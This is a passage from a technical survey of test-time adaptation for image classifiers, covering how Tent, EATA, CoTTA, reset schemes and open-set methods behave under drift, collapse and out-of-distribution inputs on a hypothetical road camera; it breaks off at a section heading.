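The mix of classes in a batch also matters. Suppose a channel has an average value of 5 for bicycles and 1 for other vehicles. In a batch with 10% bicycles, the mean is 1.4 and a typical bicycle is 3.6 above it. If a cycle race passes and the batch is all bicycles, the mean is 5, so subtracting it leaves a typical bicycle at zero and removes the signal that identified it. *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) finds that class diversity is vital to performance, and adds statistics from earlier batches to increase it.

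In real streams, similar inputs often arrive one after another. *NOTE* (2022) found that both batch statistics and Tent did much worse on such time-ordered data. A running average of the statistics was not a reliable fix, since a method that used one also degraded. Larger batches recovered some of the loss because they contained a better mix of classes. On the road, however, a larger batch may mix daylight with dusk, because 200 images span four hours on average at 1,200 images a day.

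*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how badly Tent can fail under these conditions. The table shows average accuracy (%) on ImageNet-C at the highest severity for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-Base, a vision transformer.

| Network | Normalisation | No adaptation | Tent, one image at a time | Tent, images in class order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Batch | 18.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
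| ResNet-50 | Group | 30.6 | 21.5 | 22.0 |
| ViT-Base | Layer | 29.9 | 47.7 | 47.3 |

When Tent adapted a model with batch normalisation to one image at a time, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 2.1% when the images arrived in class order, even in batches of 64. Wang and colleagues had shuffled their test images, so the effect of class order did not appear in their original results.

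### Networks without batch normalisation

Group and layer normalisation, the other two types in the table, compute the mean and variance from each image's own features, so a prediction doesn't depend on the rest of the batch and there are no stored statistics to replace. These layers still have scales and shifts, which Tent can adjust with the same entropy loss, as *MixTTA* (2026) describes. But the network can't get the improvement that batch statistics gave in the CIFAR tests.

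The gradient step can also lower accuracy for reasons that don't depend on batch statistics. When images arrived in class order, Tent raised the transformer's average accuracy from 29.9% to 47.3% but lowered its accuracy on images with snow from 15.8% to 7.7%. For the ResNet with group normalisation, Tent raised accuracy on pixelated images from 28.4% to 49.4% but lowered it in fog from 33.6% to 1.8%. When Niu and colleagues mixed all 15 corruptions at the highest severity, Tent lowered the accuracy of both networks, to 13.4% for the ResNet and 16.5% for the transformer. At medium severity, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2% but still lowered the ResNet's.

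Group normalisation isn't always the safer choice for Tent. With severe Gaussian noise and evenly mixed classes, Tent improved the ResNet with batch normalisation but made the one with group normalisation worse.

Tent can also increase the error of a network with batch normalisation if the network keeps its stored statistics. In *Test-time Batch Normalization* (2022), Tent raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 17.7% with stored statistics, but lowered it from 10.9% to 9.2% with batch statistics. Part of that improvement came from each image's influence on the gradients of the others through the shared mean and variance. With this influence blocked, the error was 10.3%.

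### Rising confidence

Tent directly optimises for confidence, so confidence can rise faster than accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of this gap. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the absolute differences between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. In *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), Tent reduced the error rate on ImageNet-C from 55.8% to 51.0% but made the network's confidence less reliable, raising the ECE from 5.3% to 12.6%.

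Tent's calibration can worsen without further drift. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, ran Tent on images that all had the same kind of noise, and the calibration error tripled from the start of the run to the end. A standard correction, fitted before deployment, divides all logits by a fixed temperature chosen on the original data. This didn't solve the problem, and Tent still had an ECE of 22.7% in tests across all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C.

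Nam and colleagues reduced this to 6.4% by replacing the network's confidence with how often its predicted class stays the same when the image's style changes. Their method changes the mean and spread of the image's early features 20 times, which alters its style but should preserve its content. It lowers this confidence if the prediction also stays the same when the content changes, because the prediction then probably doesn't depend on what the image shows. They tested whether the confidence matched the accuracy on known classes, which doesn't show whether it also separates known from unknown classes.

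### Why the old threshold no longer fits

An OOD threshold set before adaptation was chosen for the old network's scores. Suppose a two-class detector flags images with a confidence below 70%, and Tent's updates multiply every logit by 1.5. An image with 70% confidence now has 78%, and every image that was between 64% and 70% moves above the threshold. The detector now accepts these images whether they are in-distribution or OOD, so false alarms fall and misses rise. In this example the ranking of the images stays the same, so a new threshold of 78% would restore the old decisions. Real updates change the scores of different images by different amounts, which can also change the ranking and the AUROC.

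Tent also changes other out-of-distribution scores. Multiplying the logits by 1.5 changes an energy of about −10 to about −15 if one logit is much larger than the rest. Nearest-neighbour distances change because the adapted network produces different features, while the reference memory still contains those from before adaptation.

The shift isn't always in the same direction. Nado and colleagues found that batch statistics slightly lowered confidence on ImageNet-C. Turning on Tent can therefore cause more false alarms at first, before its gradient steps push confidence up again. The threshold needs regular resets, but a sliding window of stored scores is a poor basis for them because the scores come from different versions of the network. With six updates a day, a four-day window mixes scores from about 24 versions.

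The operator should therefore store the confirmed ID *images* and score them again with the current network before each reset. With batch normalisation, the statistics for this step should come from recent live traffic, because a batch of stored vehicles would have its own mean and variance, and the threshold would fit that batch instead of the stream. Even with live statistics, the threshold is right only on average, because each new batch changes the scores again. Keeping the same statistics between resets reduces this variation but slows the response when snow begins.

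## Keeping adaptation stable over long streams

Most of the tests described so far gave Tent a fresh copy of the network for each condition. A deployed camera keeps updating the same network, so mistakes on one batch affect how it learns from the next. On a long stream this can end in *collapse*, where the network assigns nearly every image to a few classes. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader definition, also used below, in which a model has collapsed once it is less accurate than the same network without adaptation (the frozen baseline).

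### How collapse happens

Suppose half the vehicles in the snow are lorries and half are buses. The network gives every lorry a logit of 2 for "lorry" against "bus" and every bus a logit of −1, so it classifies all of them correctly. As in the earlier example, Tent adds a single shift to every logit and adjusts that shift in steps of size 1.

The lorries pull the shift up with strength 0.210 and the buses pull it down with strength 0.197, so the shift slowly increases. This lowers the network's confidence on the buses, which weakens their pull further. After about 50 steps the buses' logit passes zero. The network now classifies them as lorries, and they start to pull the shift up too. Ten steps later, it gives each bus a 73% probability of being a lorry.

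Accuracy stays at 100% for 50 steps and then drops to 50%. Average entropy falls throughout, from 0.47 at the start to 0.44 when accuracy drops and 0.34 ten steps later, so an operator who watched only entropy would see steady improvement. A learning rate ten times smaller would delay the failure to roughly step 500 but wouldn't prevent it.

With logits of 2 and −2 instead, the two pulls cancel, and a small shift in either direction corrects itself because the less confident group pulls harder. Below about 82% confidence, the group losing confidence pulls less and less, so the shift grows. Collapse is therefore more likely on difficult images. Press and colleagues similarly found that, in a model with one batch-normalisation layer and one linear layer, Tent either settled at high accuracy or improved at first and then collapsed, depending on the noise in the data.

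### Warning signs that need no labels

The most direct sign is a narrowing spread of predicted classes. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, average the logits over a batch, turn the averages into probabilities $\hat p_c$ and compute the *concentration*:

$$C_t = \sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c$$

With five classes, this is −1.61 when the probabilities are equal and 0 when one class has all the probability. On a difficult stream, Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between concentration and accuracy. (This is presumably its size without the sign, since accuracy should fall as concentration rises.)

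A cycle race also narrows the spread of predicted classes, so the operator can run the frozen network on the same images to check whether the traffic or the adaptation caused the change. If the frozen network still predicts a mixture of vehicles where the adapted network predicts only lorries, adaptation is the likely cause. Disagreement between the two networks isn't necessarily a problem, because useful adaptation also changes predictions.

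The distance from the original weights gives a later warning. Press and colleagues found that the adapted weights kept growing in every layer, but grew explosively only after accuracy had collapsed. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model collapsed, the *effective rank* of its features, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, fell severely.

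An operator with some labelled images can also measure the *negative flip rate*, the share of images that the original network classifies correctly but the adapted one gets wrong. Unlike decision churn, this rate counts only harmful changes.

### Early remedies: EATA, SAR and CoTTA

Three methods from 2022 and 2023 introduced most of the mechanisms that later work combines.

**EATA** (2022) restricts what the network learns from and how far it can move. It ignores any image whose prediction has an entropy $H$ above $H_0 = 0.4 \log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, and gives the others a weight of $e^{H_0 - H}$. With 1,000 classes, $H_0$ is 2.76, so a prediction with entropy 0.5 has a weight of 9.6 and one with entropy 2.5 has a weight of 1.3. The redundancy filter described earlier stops a long convoy of lorries from dominating the updates. Finally, it adds a penalty to the loss:

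$$\lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^0)^2$$

$\theta_i^0$ is the original value of parameter $i$, and $F_i$ is its importance, estimated from squared gradients. Guha Majumdar and Saha estimated $F_i$ from 4,000 clean images. The penalty limits forgetting and long-run churn, but it slows the response to a new condition. The entropy filter can't remove confident mistakes.

**SAR** (2023) combines a similar filter with a search for flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Before each update, it finds the small change in the weights that would raise the entropy most, computes the gradient at those changed weights, and applies it to the current weights. In a flat region, a bad batch should change fewer decisions. If the loss falls so low that it suggests collapse, SAR restores the original weights. This reset can come too late. In the lorry example, the entropy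 was still 0.34 after the model had labelled every bus a lorry. When Lim and colleagues added SAR's reset rule to another method, its average accuracy on long streams fell from 33.9% to 31.7%.

**CoTTA** (2022) uses two copies of the network. The *student* learns from pseudo-labels that the *teacher* supplies, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's:

$$\theta_n^{\text{teacher}} = \beta\,\theta_{n-1}^{\text{teacher}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_n^{\text{student}}$$

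CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over altered copies of each image, which makes the pseudo-labels less noisy. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, which reduces churn from one batch to the next, but the teacher still drifts with the student over time. With the usual $\beta = 0.999$, the original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates and less than 0.01% after 10,000. To limit this forgetting, CoTTA also resets a random 0.1% of the student's weights to their original values after every update.

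### The Continually Changing Corruptions benchmark

Researchers first tested these methods over time by joining the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity into one stream of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues suspected that the stream was too short, and that its abrupt changes and uneven difficulty obscured the results, so they built a longer benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images in each run.

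CCC applies two corruptions to every image, one fading out in steps of a quarter of a severity level while the other fades in. To keep the difficulty constant, Press and colleagues measured the frozen network's accuracy on more than 463 million corrupted images and chose combinations that kept it near 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard). Each difficulty level has three transition speeds and three orders of corruptions.

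They also tested RDumb, a deliberately simple method that uses EATA's filters and weights without the penalty and restores the original network after every 1,000 batches. The table gives average accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 with batches of 64.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
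| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Without its penalty, EATA scored 2 points higher on the shorter stream but collapsed on CCC-Medium. CoTTA collapsed at all three levels despite its averaging and random restoration. EATA remained stable with this network but not with a vision transformer, where its accuracy on CCC-Medium was 38.5%, below both the frozen baseline (42.0%) and RDumb (50.2%), and a stronger penalty didn't help.

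RDumb did better than EATA with seven of nine networks on CCC-Medium and about equally well with the other two, but EATA did better with four of the nine on CCC-Hard. Still, it was surprising that such a simple reset could match or beat methods designed to prevent collapse.

Periodic resetting works because the underlying method adapts quickly. On corruptions set aside for tuning, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy on these corruptions was similar with resets every 500 batches (46.0%), 1,000 batches (46.7%) and 2,000 batches (46.4%), but was only 42.1% with resets every 125 batches.

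A road camera that records 1,200 images a day fills about 19 batches of 64 daily, so a reset every 1,000 batches would happen about every 53 days. A reset could easily fall in the middle of a snowy week. Each reset also changes the OOD scores abruptly, so the operator has to set a new threshold immediately.

All these images belong to known classes, so the benchmark measures classification accuracy, not how well a detector flags unknown objects.

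### Why a shorter test found no collapse

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) also ran Tent without resets and saw no collapse. Their stream contained 256 batches from six CIFAR-10-C corruptions at the highest severity, in blocks of 32 batches. Two corruptions came back after 160 batches of other conditions, and Tent's accuracy was slightly higher the second time, rising from 74.4% to 76.4% on Gaussian noise and from 86.5% to 86.7% on motion blur.

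Sójka and colleagues ran Tent through all 15 corruptions 20 times, with batches of 64. Its accuracy averaged 20.1%, compared with 56.5% for the frozen baseline.

Easier data is an unlikely explanation, because both studies used a WideResNet-28 from the same collection, and the frozen model had the same accuracy over all 15 corruptions in both. The main difference is the length of the stream. If each corruption had the standard 10,000 images, the repeated stream produced about 47,000 updates, more than 180 times as many as the shorter test. A CCC run produces about 117,000 updates.

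How soon adaptation collapses depends on the difficulty of the data and the learning rate. On CCC, with the same learning rate and number of images, EATA without its penalty stayed more accurate than the frozen baseline at the Easy level but fell to 1.1% accuracy at the Medium level. On the repeated CIFAR-10-C stream, a tenfold increase in CoTTA's learning rate reduced its accuracy from 56.0% to 10.3%, close to chance for ten classes. Guha Majumdar and Saha used a learning rate of 0.001 with the Adam optimiser, while Press and colleagues used 0.00025 for Tent with plain gradient descent. These rates aren't directly comparable because Adam rescales each step.

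The two results are therefore compatible, because Tent can be stable for 256 updates and still fail later. On the road camera, 256 batches of 64 would take two weeks, so a successful two-week trial would be poor evidence that adaptation is safe for a whole winter.

### Freezing the teacher

Sójka and colleagues tested setting $\beta = 1$ in methods like CoTTA, so that the teacher keeps its original weights throughout. The student can then drift, but its mistakes no longer affect the pseudo-labels. They compared averaged and frozen teachers with two losses. A *consistency* loss makes the student's predictions match the teacher's. A *contrastive* loss pulls together the features of different views of an image and pushes apart those of different images. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent.

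| Loss | Teacher | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Averaged | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency | Frozen | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive | Averaged | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive | Frozen | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

After one pass, the averaged teacher looked about as good as the frozen one. It began to decline only after the second or third pass, so a standard test would not have shown the problem. With a slower average ($\beta = 0.9999$), CoTTA did better than with a frozen teacher over 20 passes but worse over 100.

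With the consistency loss, however, the frozen teacher gave almost no benefit over batch statistics alone, which reached 31.4% and 27.3% on the two long streams without any training. The student was stable mainly because it had learned to copy a stable teacher. Across five long benchmarks, batch statistics alone averaged 46.4%, while frozen-teacher versions of CoTTA and two similar methods averaged 44.5% to 46.1%. A version of AdaContrast, which uses the contrastive loss, averaged 50.4%, still below RDumb's 53.3%.

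The negative flip rate stayed constant with a frozen teacher and rose over time in most experiments with an averaged one. A frozen teacher therefore limits forgetting and harmful changes in predictions, but it also limits how well the student adapts after a shift. Freezing CoTTA's teacher lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4% on the repeated ImageNet-C stream but raised it from 8.3% to 26.3% on CCC, and an operator can't know in advance which kind of stream to expect.

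### When and where to reset

Resetting on a fixed schedule can discard a network that is working well. Lim and colleagues compared accuracy over the ten batches before and after each of RDumb's resets on CCC-Hard. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, while the others raised it by an average of 4.3 points. Overall, a reset therefore lowered accuracy by about 2 points at first, and its benefit came from preventing collapse later. After a harmful reset, the network needed an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier accuracy, which would take the road camera 11 days.

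Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), published in March 2026, chooses the time and extent of each reset from the concentration $C_t$:

1. Keep a running average $\bar C$ of the concentration, starting from a high value so that no reset happens too early.
2. Reset when the current batch's concentration exceeds the average, $C_t > \bar C_{t-1}$.
3. Restore the original weights only in the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels starts. The share of layers to restore is $r_t = 0.5 + 20\,(C_t - \bar C_{t-1})$ for a ResNet-50, up to a maximum of 1.
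4. Return the running average to its high starting value.

If concentration exceeds the average by 0.01, ASR restores the last 70% of the layers. To recover useful knowledge after a reset, it saves averages of the adapted weights from earlier periods. A penalty then pulls the important weights towards these averages, more strongly when the adapted network's predictions differ more often from the original network's.

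The next table shows accuracy, in percent, when resets are added to two methods. ROID (2024) minimises entropy but continually mixes some of the original weights back in.

| Method | Resets | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA without its penalty | None | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| EATA without its penalty | Every 1,000 batches | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| EATA without its penalty | ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
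| ROID | None | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID | Every 1,000 batches | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID | ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

The paper's headline improvement of 44% on CCC-Hard is relative. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points, from 15.4% to 22.2%, and by less than 3 points at the easier levels. Absolute results also vary between implementations. EATA scored 0.8% on CCC-Hard in Lim and colleagues' tests and 8.7% in Press and colleagues' tests.

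Restoring only part of the network seems to matter more than choosing the exact part. On one CCC run at each difficulty level, full ASR averaged 38.3% accuracy, compared with 37.9% when it restored a fixed half of the layers and 35.4% when it restored all of them. Replacing ASR's trigger with a fixed interval gave 35.9% at the best interval tried, 20,000 batches. These comparisons may overstate ASR's advantage somewhat, because Lim and colleagues had tuned its settings on 5% of the same CCC-Hard run.

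The trigger also fires when the network is healthy, because ordinary variation between batches will push $C_t$ above the running average once that average has settled near the usual concentration. Lim and colleagues accept these false alarms, and accuracy improved when they changed the starting value to allow more of them. ASR may therefore work partly because it makes frequent partial resets that do little damage.

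About 38% of ASR's resets still did harm, but the average loss was only 2.5 points, and recovery took 32 batches, or less than two days on the road camera. Each reset should therefore cause less churn than a full reset. ASR also preserved more of what the model had learned. In a test that repeated four corruptions 20 times, ROID's accuracy rose from 35.7% in the first round to 43.0% in the last with ASR, compared with 35.6% to 35.8% with resets every 1,000 batches.

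These gains require 60% more computing time per batch than ROID alone. ASR also needs batches of a reasonable size. Its accuracy on CCC-Easy was 25.6% with four images per batch and 6.5% with two. Resets don't prevent failure for every combination of network and method. With a very small vision transformer, ROID scored 0.1% on CCC-Hard with or without either kind of reset.

### Two teachers at different speeds

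Iftee, Hossain and colleagues (2025) argue in *SloMo-Fast* that resets are harmful when conditions recur, because they erase knowledge the network will need again. Their method trains a student with two teachers. The fast teacher is a running average of the student and follows the current condition. The slow teacher updates only its batch-normalisation layers and is meant to learn features that work in all the conditions seen so far.

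The fast teacher supplies a small store of reliable features for each class. A feature is stored only if its prediction has low entropy and passes a test on altered copies of the image, such as ones with shuffled patches. The slow teacher then learns to keep its features close to the weighted average of the stored features for the same class and away from those of other classes. The final prediction is the sum of the student's and the slow teacher's outputs. In principle, this makes predictions fluctuate less when the student changes suddenly and speeds up recovery when snow returns.

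According to the paper's text, the test with altered images keeps features whose predictions stay stable under the alterations, but the formula keeps those whose confidence drops by more than a set amount. The formula makes sense for shuffled patches, since a network that recognises a lorry by its shape should become less sure when shuffling destroys the shape. Even with this test, wrong pseudo-labels can get into the store, as they can into a detector's reference memory.

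Iftee and colleagues report an average error of 34.7% over 11 settings on five datasets, at least 1.5 points lower than competing methods. One setting repeats groups of corruptions in a cycle. The average error doesn't distinguish forgetting from slow recovery. Their criticism of resets applies to RDumb, which improved almost not at all over 20 rounds of the same corruptions, but it applies less well to ASR, which kept improving on that stream.

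### Tracking class prototypes with a state-space model

A more cautious approach freezes almost the whole network. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2024) presents STAD, a method designed for gradual drift that changes only the last layer. STAD replaces that layer's weights with one *prototype* per class, a vector that points to the centre of the class's features.

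A *state-space model* estimates something hidden that changes over time from noisy observations. Here the hidden quantities are the prototypes and the observations are the features of unlabelled images. For each batch, STAD goes through these steps:

1. Scale every feature vector to length one.
2. Assume that each prototype has moved only a little since the previous batch.
3. Estimate how likely each image is to belong to each class, given the current prototypes.
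4. Move each prototype towards the features that probably belong to it, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.
5. Classify the images with the new prototypes.

In simplified form, the new prototype for class $k$ points in the direction

$$\kappa_{\text{trans}}\,w_{t-1,k} + \kappa_{\text{ems}} \sum_n r_{nk}\,h_n$$

where $w_{t-1,k}$ is the old prototype, $h_n$ is the feature vector of image $n$, and $r_{nk}$ is the probability that the image belongs to the class. A large $\kappa_{\text{trans}}$ means that prototypes move slowly, and a large $\kappa_{\text{ems}}$ means that features lie close to their prototype. Suppose these values are 100 and 10. If ten snowy lorries all lie 20 degrees from the old lorry prototype, and the model is sure that they are lorries, the old prototype and the new images have equal weight. The prototype moves by 10 degrees. A single such image would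 move it by less than 2 degrees.

Schirmer and colleagues tested STAD on three datasets that drifted naturally. Yearbook contains the school portraits described earlier, EVIS contains photographs of vehicles and electronic products from 2009 to 2020, and FMoW-Time contains satellite images covering 62 kinds of land use. In the "sorted" columns, images arrived one class after another. Values are accuracy in percent.

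| Method | Yearbook, mixed | Yearbook, sorted | EVIS, mixed | EVIS, sorted | FMoW-Time, mixed | FMoW-Time, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 81.3 | 81.3 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| Tent | 84.5 | 70.5 | 45.7 | 14.5 | 67.9 | 10.2 |
| SAR | 84.5 | 70.5 | 45.8 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 10.3 |
| LAME | 81.6 | 82.7 | 56.7 | 69.4 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| STAD | 85.5 | 84.5 | 56.7 | 62.1 | 68.9 | 86.3 |

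When classes were mixed, STAD clearly helped only on Yearbook. Its 17-point gain on FMoW-Time appeared only when the images were sorted by class, and LAME, which only adjusts the classifier's outputs, gained 14 points in the same setting. Most of STAD's gain there probably comes from exploiting runs of the same class rather than from tracking drift over the years. Road traffic is much less sorted than these class-ordered streams, so an operator should expect results closer to those with mixed classes.

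STAD still depends on the link between time steps. Removing it lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 61.0% on mixed Yearbook data and from 86.3% to 68.9% on sorted FMoW-Time data.

STAD can't correct features that the frozen layers have damaged. On CIFAR-10-C, with severity rising step by step, it averaged 77.0%, compared with 73.5% for the frozen baseline and 87.6% for Tent. Handling severe noise or blur on the road camera would therefore require a method that changes earlier layers.

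Because the prototypes move gradually, sudden churn should be rare, but recovery after overnight snow may be slow. The prototypes can lose their summer positions, but the frozen layers don't change, so a detector can keep using nearest-neighbour distances to stored features without rebuilding the reference memory after each update. Softmax confidence and energy do change with the prototypes, so a threshold on either still needs to be reset regularly.

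STAD also offers a possible warning sign. As corruption became more severe, the prototypes moved closer together and accuracy fell. The operator could track the angles between prototypes without labels, and have someone check a sample of images when two prototypes, such as those for lorry and bus, begin to converge.

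## Adapting the classifier when unknown classes are in the stream

The adaptation tests in the last two sections used only images from known classes. On a real road, the stream also includes images of unknown classes, such as deer, and Tent lowers the entropy of its predictions for those images too. This is a problem for any detector based on confidence, because such a detector depends on the network being unsure about unknown classes.

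Suppose the detector flags images with a confidence below 70%, which means an OOD score above −0.70. Given an image of a deer in the snow, the network outputs a logit of 0.40 for "lorry" against "bus". The table shows five updates on this image, using the two-class gradient and step size of 1 from before. For simplicity, it treats the deer's logit separately.

| Updates | Logit | Confidence | OOD score | Decision |
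|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 60% | −0.60 | Flagged |
| 1 | 0.50 | 62% | −0.62 | Flagged |
| 2 | 0.61 | 65% | −0.65 | Flagged |
| 3 | 0.75 | 68% | −0.68 | Flagged |
| 4 | 0.92 | 71% | −0.71 | Accepted |
| 5 | 1.10 | 75% | −0.75 | Accepted |

After four updates, the detector accepts the deer as a lorry. A real lorry that started at 95% reaches only 97% over the same updates, so the gap between the two shrinks from 35 points to 26.

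The deer doesn't even have to be in the batch. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, write the logit for class $k$ as

$$f_k(x) = \lVert w_k \rVert\,\lVert \phi(x) \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

where $w_k$ is the class's weight vector in the last layer and $\theta_k$ is its angle to the image's features. Tent leaves $w_k$ alone, so the easy way to gain confidence is to make the features longer. When Zhao and colleagues lowered entropy only on images they believed to be ID, the features of all inputs grew longer, including those of unknown classes.

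A new threshold would fix the problem in the table, but in practice the ranking also gets worse. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) mixed CIFAR-10-C half and half with equally corrupted house numbers. Tent raised accuracy on the known classes from 81.7% to 85.3% but lowered AUROC from 77.9% to 70.0%.

### Distorted batch statistics

*Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) describes a second harm, that unknown classes distort the normalisation statistics. In the earlier example, the channel had mean 4 and standard deviation 2 on snowy vehicles. If deer average 10 with the same standard deviation and make up 20% of a batch, the batch mean becomes 5.2 and the standard deviation 3.1. A vehicle with a value of 6 then normalises to 0.26 instead of 1.

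It's hard to say how much this matters compared with the gradient steps. Li and Shelhamer ran UniEnt and OSTTA, two methods explained below, on ImageNet-C with objects from outside ImageNet's classes as the OOD data. When 75% of the images in every batch were OOD, ID accuracy was 32.4% for UniEnt and 35.0% for OSTTA. When three OOD-only batches followed each ID-only batch, which gives the same overall share, it was 32.5% and 35.1%. Keeping OOD images out of the ID batches barely helped, so the gradient updates probably caused most of the loss in accuracy here. House numbers might distort the statistics more than these objects, which resemble ImageNet's own.

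Li and Shelhamer conclude that these methods are sensitive to mixed batches but not to runs of OOD batches. I think this comparison is uneven, because the runs covered only OOD shares from 50% to 75%, while the mixed batches started at 25%.

### Filtering inputs and raising entropy

The obvious remedy is to keep suspected OOD inputs out of the update. SAR, described earlier, drops inputs with high entropy. SoTTA learns only from very confident predictions. Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, propose OSTTA, which drops an input if adaptation has lowered the network's confidence in it. The thinking is that most inputs pull the shared parameters in a useful direction, so an input that loses confidence is at odds with the majority. (During a burst, the majority may be deer.)

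UniEnt, the method from *Unified Entropy Optimization*, also learns from the inputs it rejects. It measures how similar each input is to the known classes, fits two normal distributions to the results, and treats the less similar group as OOD. It then lowers entropy on one group and raises it on the other:

$$L = \overline{H}_{\text{ID}} - \alpha_0\,\overline{H}_{\text{OOD}} - \alpha_1 H(\bar p)$$

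$\overline{H}$ is the average entropy in each group, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the batch. The last term rewards varied predictions, which helps prevent collapse. With $\alpha_0 = 1$, one step would lower the confidence on the deer from 60% to 58% instead of raising it to 62%.

Li and Shelhamer checked these filters on CIFAR-10-C and corrupted house numbers:

| Method | ID images accepted and classified correctly | OOD images rejected |
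|---|---|---|
| Tent (no filter) | 85.3% | 0% |
| SAR | 81.9% | 9.0% |
| OSTTA | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| SoTTA | 61.4% | 68.0% |
| UniEnt | 68.5% | 77.0% |

SoTTA's filter rejected two-thirds of the OOD images, but the adapted network's AUROC was 68.1%, slightly worse than Tent's. Leaving OOD images such as deer out of the update doesn't keep the network's confidence on them low, because updating on vehicle images still changes the shared parameters. UniEnt, which raises entropy on suspected OOD images, reached an AUROC of 87.2% and an accuracy of 84.6%.

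Li and Shelhamer also tried a simpler change, giving each class its own probability through a sigmoid function and retraining the last layer. Softmax probabilities have to sum to one, so Tent must raise the probability of some class. With sigmoids, lowering entropy pushes every probability below 50% towards zero, so the network can become confident that an input is none of the known classes. This change alone raised Tent's AUROC from 70.0% to 83.0%, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Tent still failed on ImageNet-C, where its accuracy was 7.0%, below the frozen baseline.

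### AUTO

Yang and colleagues designed AUTO to improve OOD detection while protecting classification accuracy. It handles one image at a time and measures confidence by the largest softmax probability, so its OOD score is that probability with the sign reversed.

1. Before deployment, compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the confidence on training images. Set an upper margin at $\mu + k_1\sigma$ and a lower margin at $\mu - k_2\sigma$.
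2. If a new image's confidence is above the upper margin, treat it as ID. It replaces the one image that the memory holds for its predicted class, and the network stays as it is.
3. If the confidence is below the lower margin, treat the image as OOD and update the last block of the network, normally twice.
4. Ignore anything in between.

The update minimises $L_{\text{id}} + L_{\text{ood}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{SC}}$. The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the memory, which starts out with training images. The second pushes the prediction for the suspected OOD image towards equal probabilities. The third compares the adapted network with a frozen copy. It is zero if both predict the same class, and otherwise

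$$L_{\text{SC}} = p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}} + \phi$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities that the adapted network gives to its own choice and to the frozen copy's choice, and $\phi$ is a fixed margin.

These updates lower confidence on all images, so AUTO keeps the upper margin fixed but moves the lower one down, using a running average of the suspected OOD images' confidence. If the lower margin is 96% after nine such images and the next has 46% confidence, the margin drops to 91%.

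The next table shows what each part contributes for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Terms in the update | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen baseline) | 83.5% | 77.5% |
| Memory only | 79.9% | 77.5% |
| Suspected OOD images only | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| Both | 12.5% | 77.6% |
| Both, plus the frozen copy | 11.9% | 77.9% |

On ImageNet, AUTO lowered a ResNet-50's FPR95 from 64.7% to 13.5%, but also lowered its accuracy by 2.7 points. Without AUTO's memory, the network forgets its classes. The frozen copy adds very little.

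These are large gains, but half of the CIFAR stream was OOD, whereas a road camera's stream might be 1% OOD. When Yang and colleagues reduced the share to 10%, with photographs of places as the OOD images, updating lowered FPR95 only from 81.5% to 77.8%.

The main tests also used ID images that hadn't drifted, and I expect drift such as snow to cause errors. Average confidence on the CIFAR-100 training images was 99.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so unless $k_2$ is large, the lower margin starts well above 90%. A snowy image of a lorry, classified with 90% confidence, would then count as OOD, and AUTO would train the network to be unsure about it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the margin misclassifies some ID images early on, even without drift.

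### ATTA

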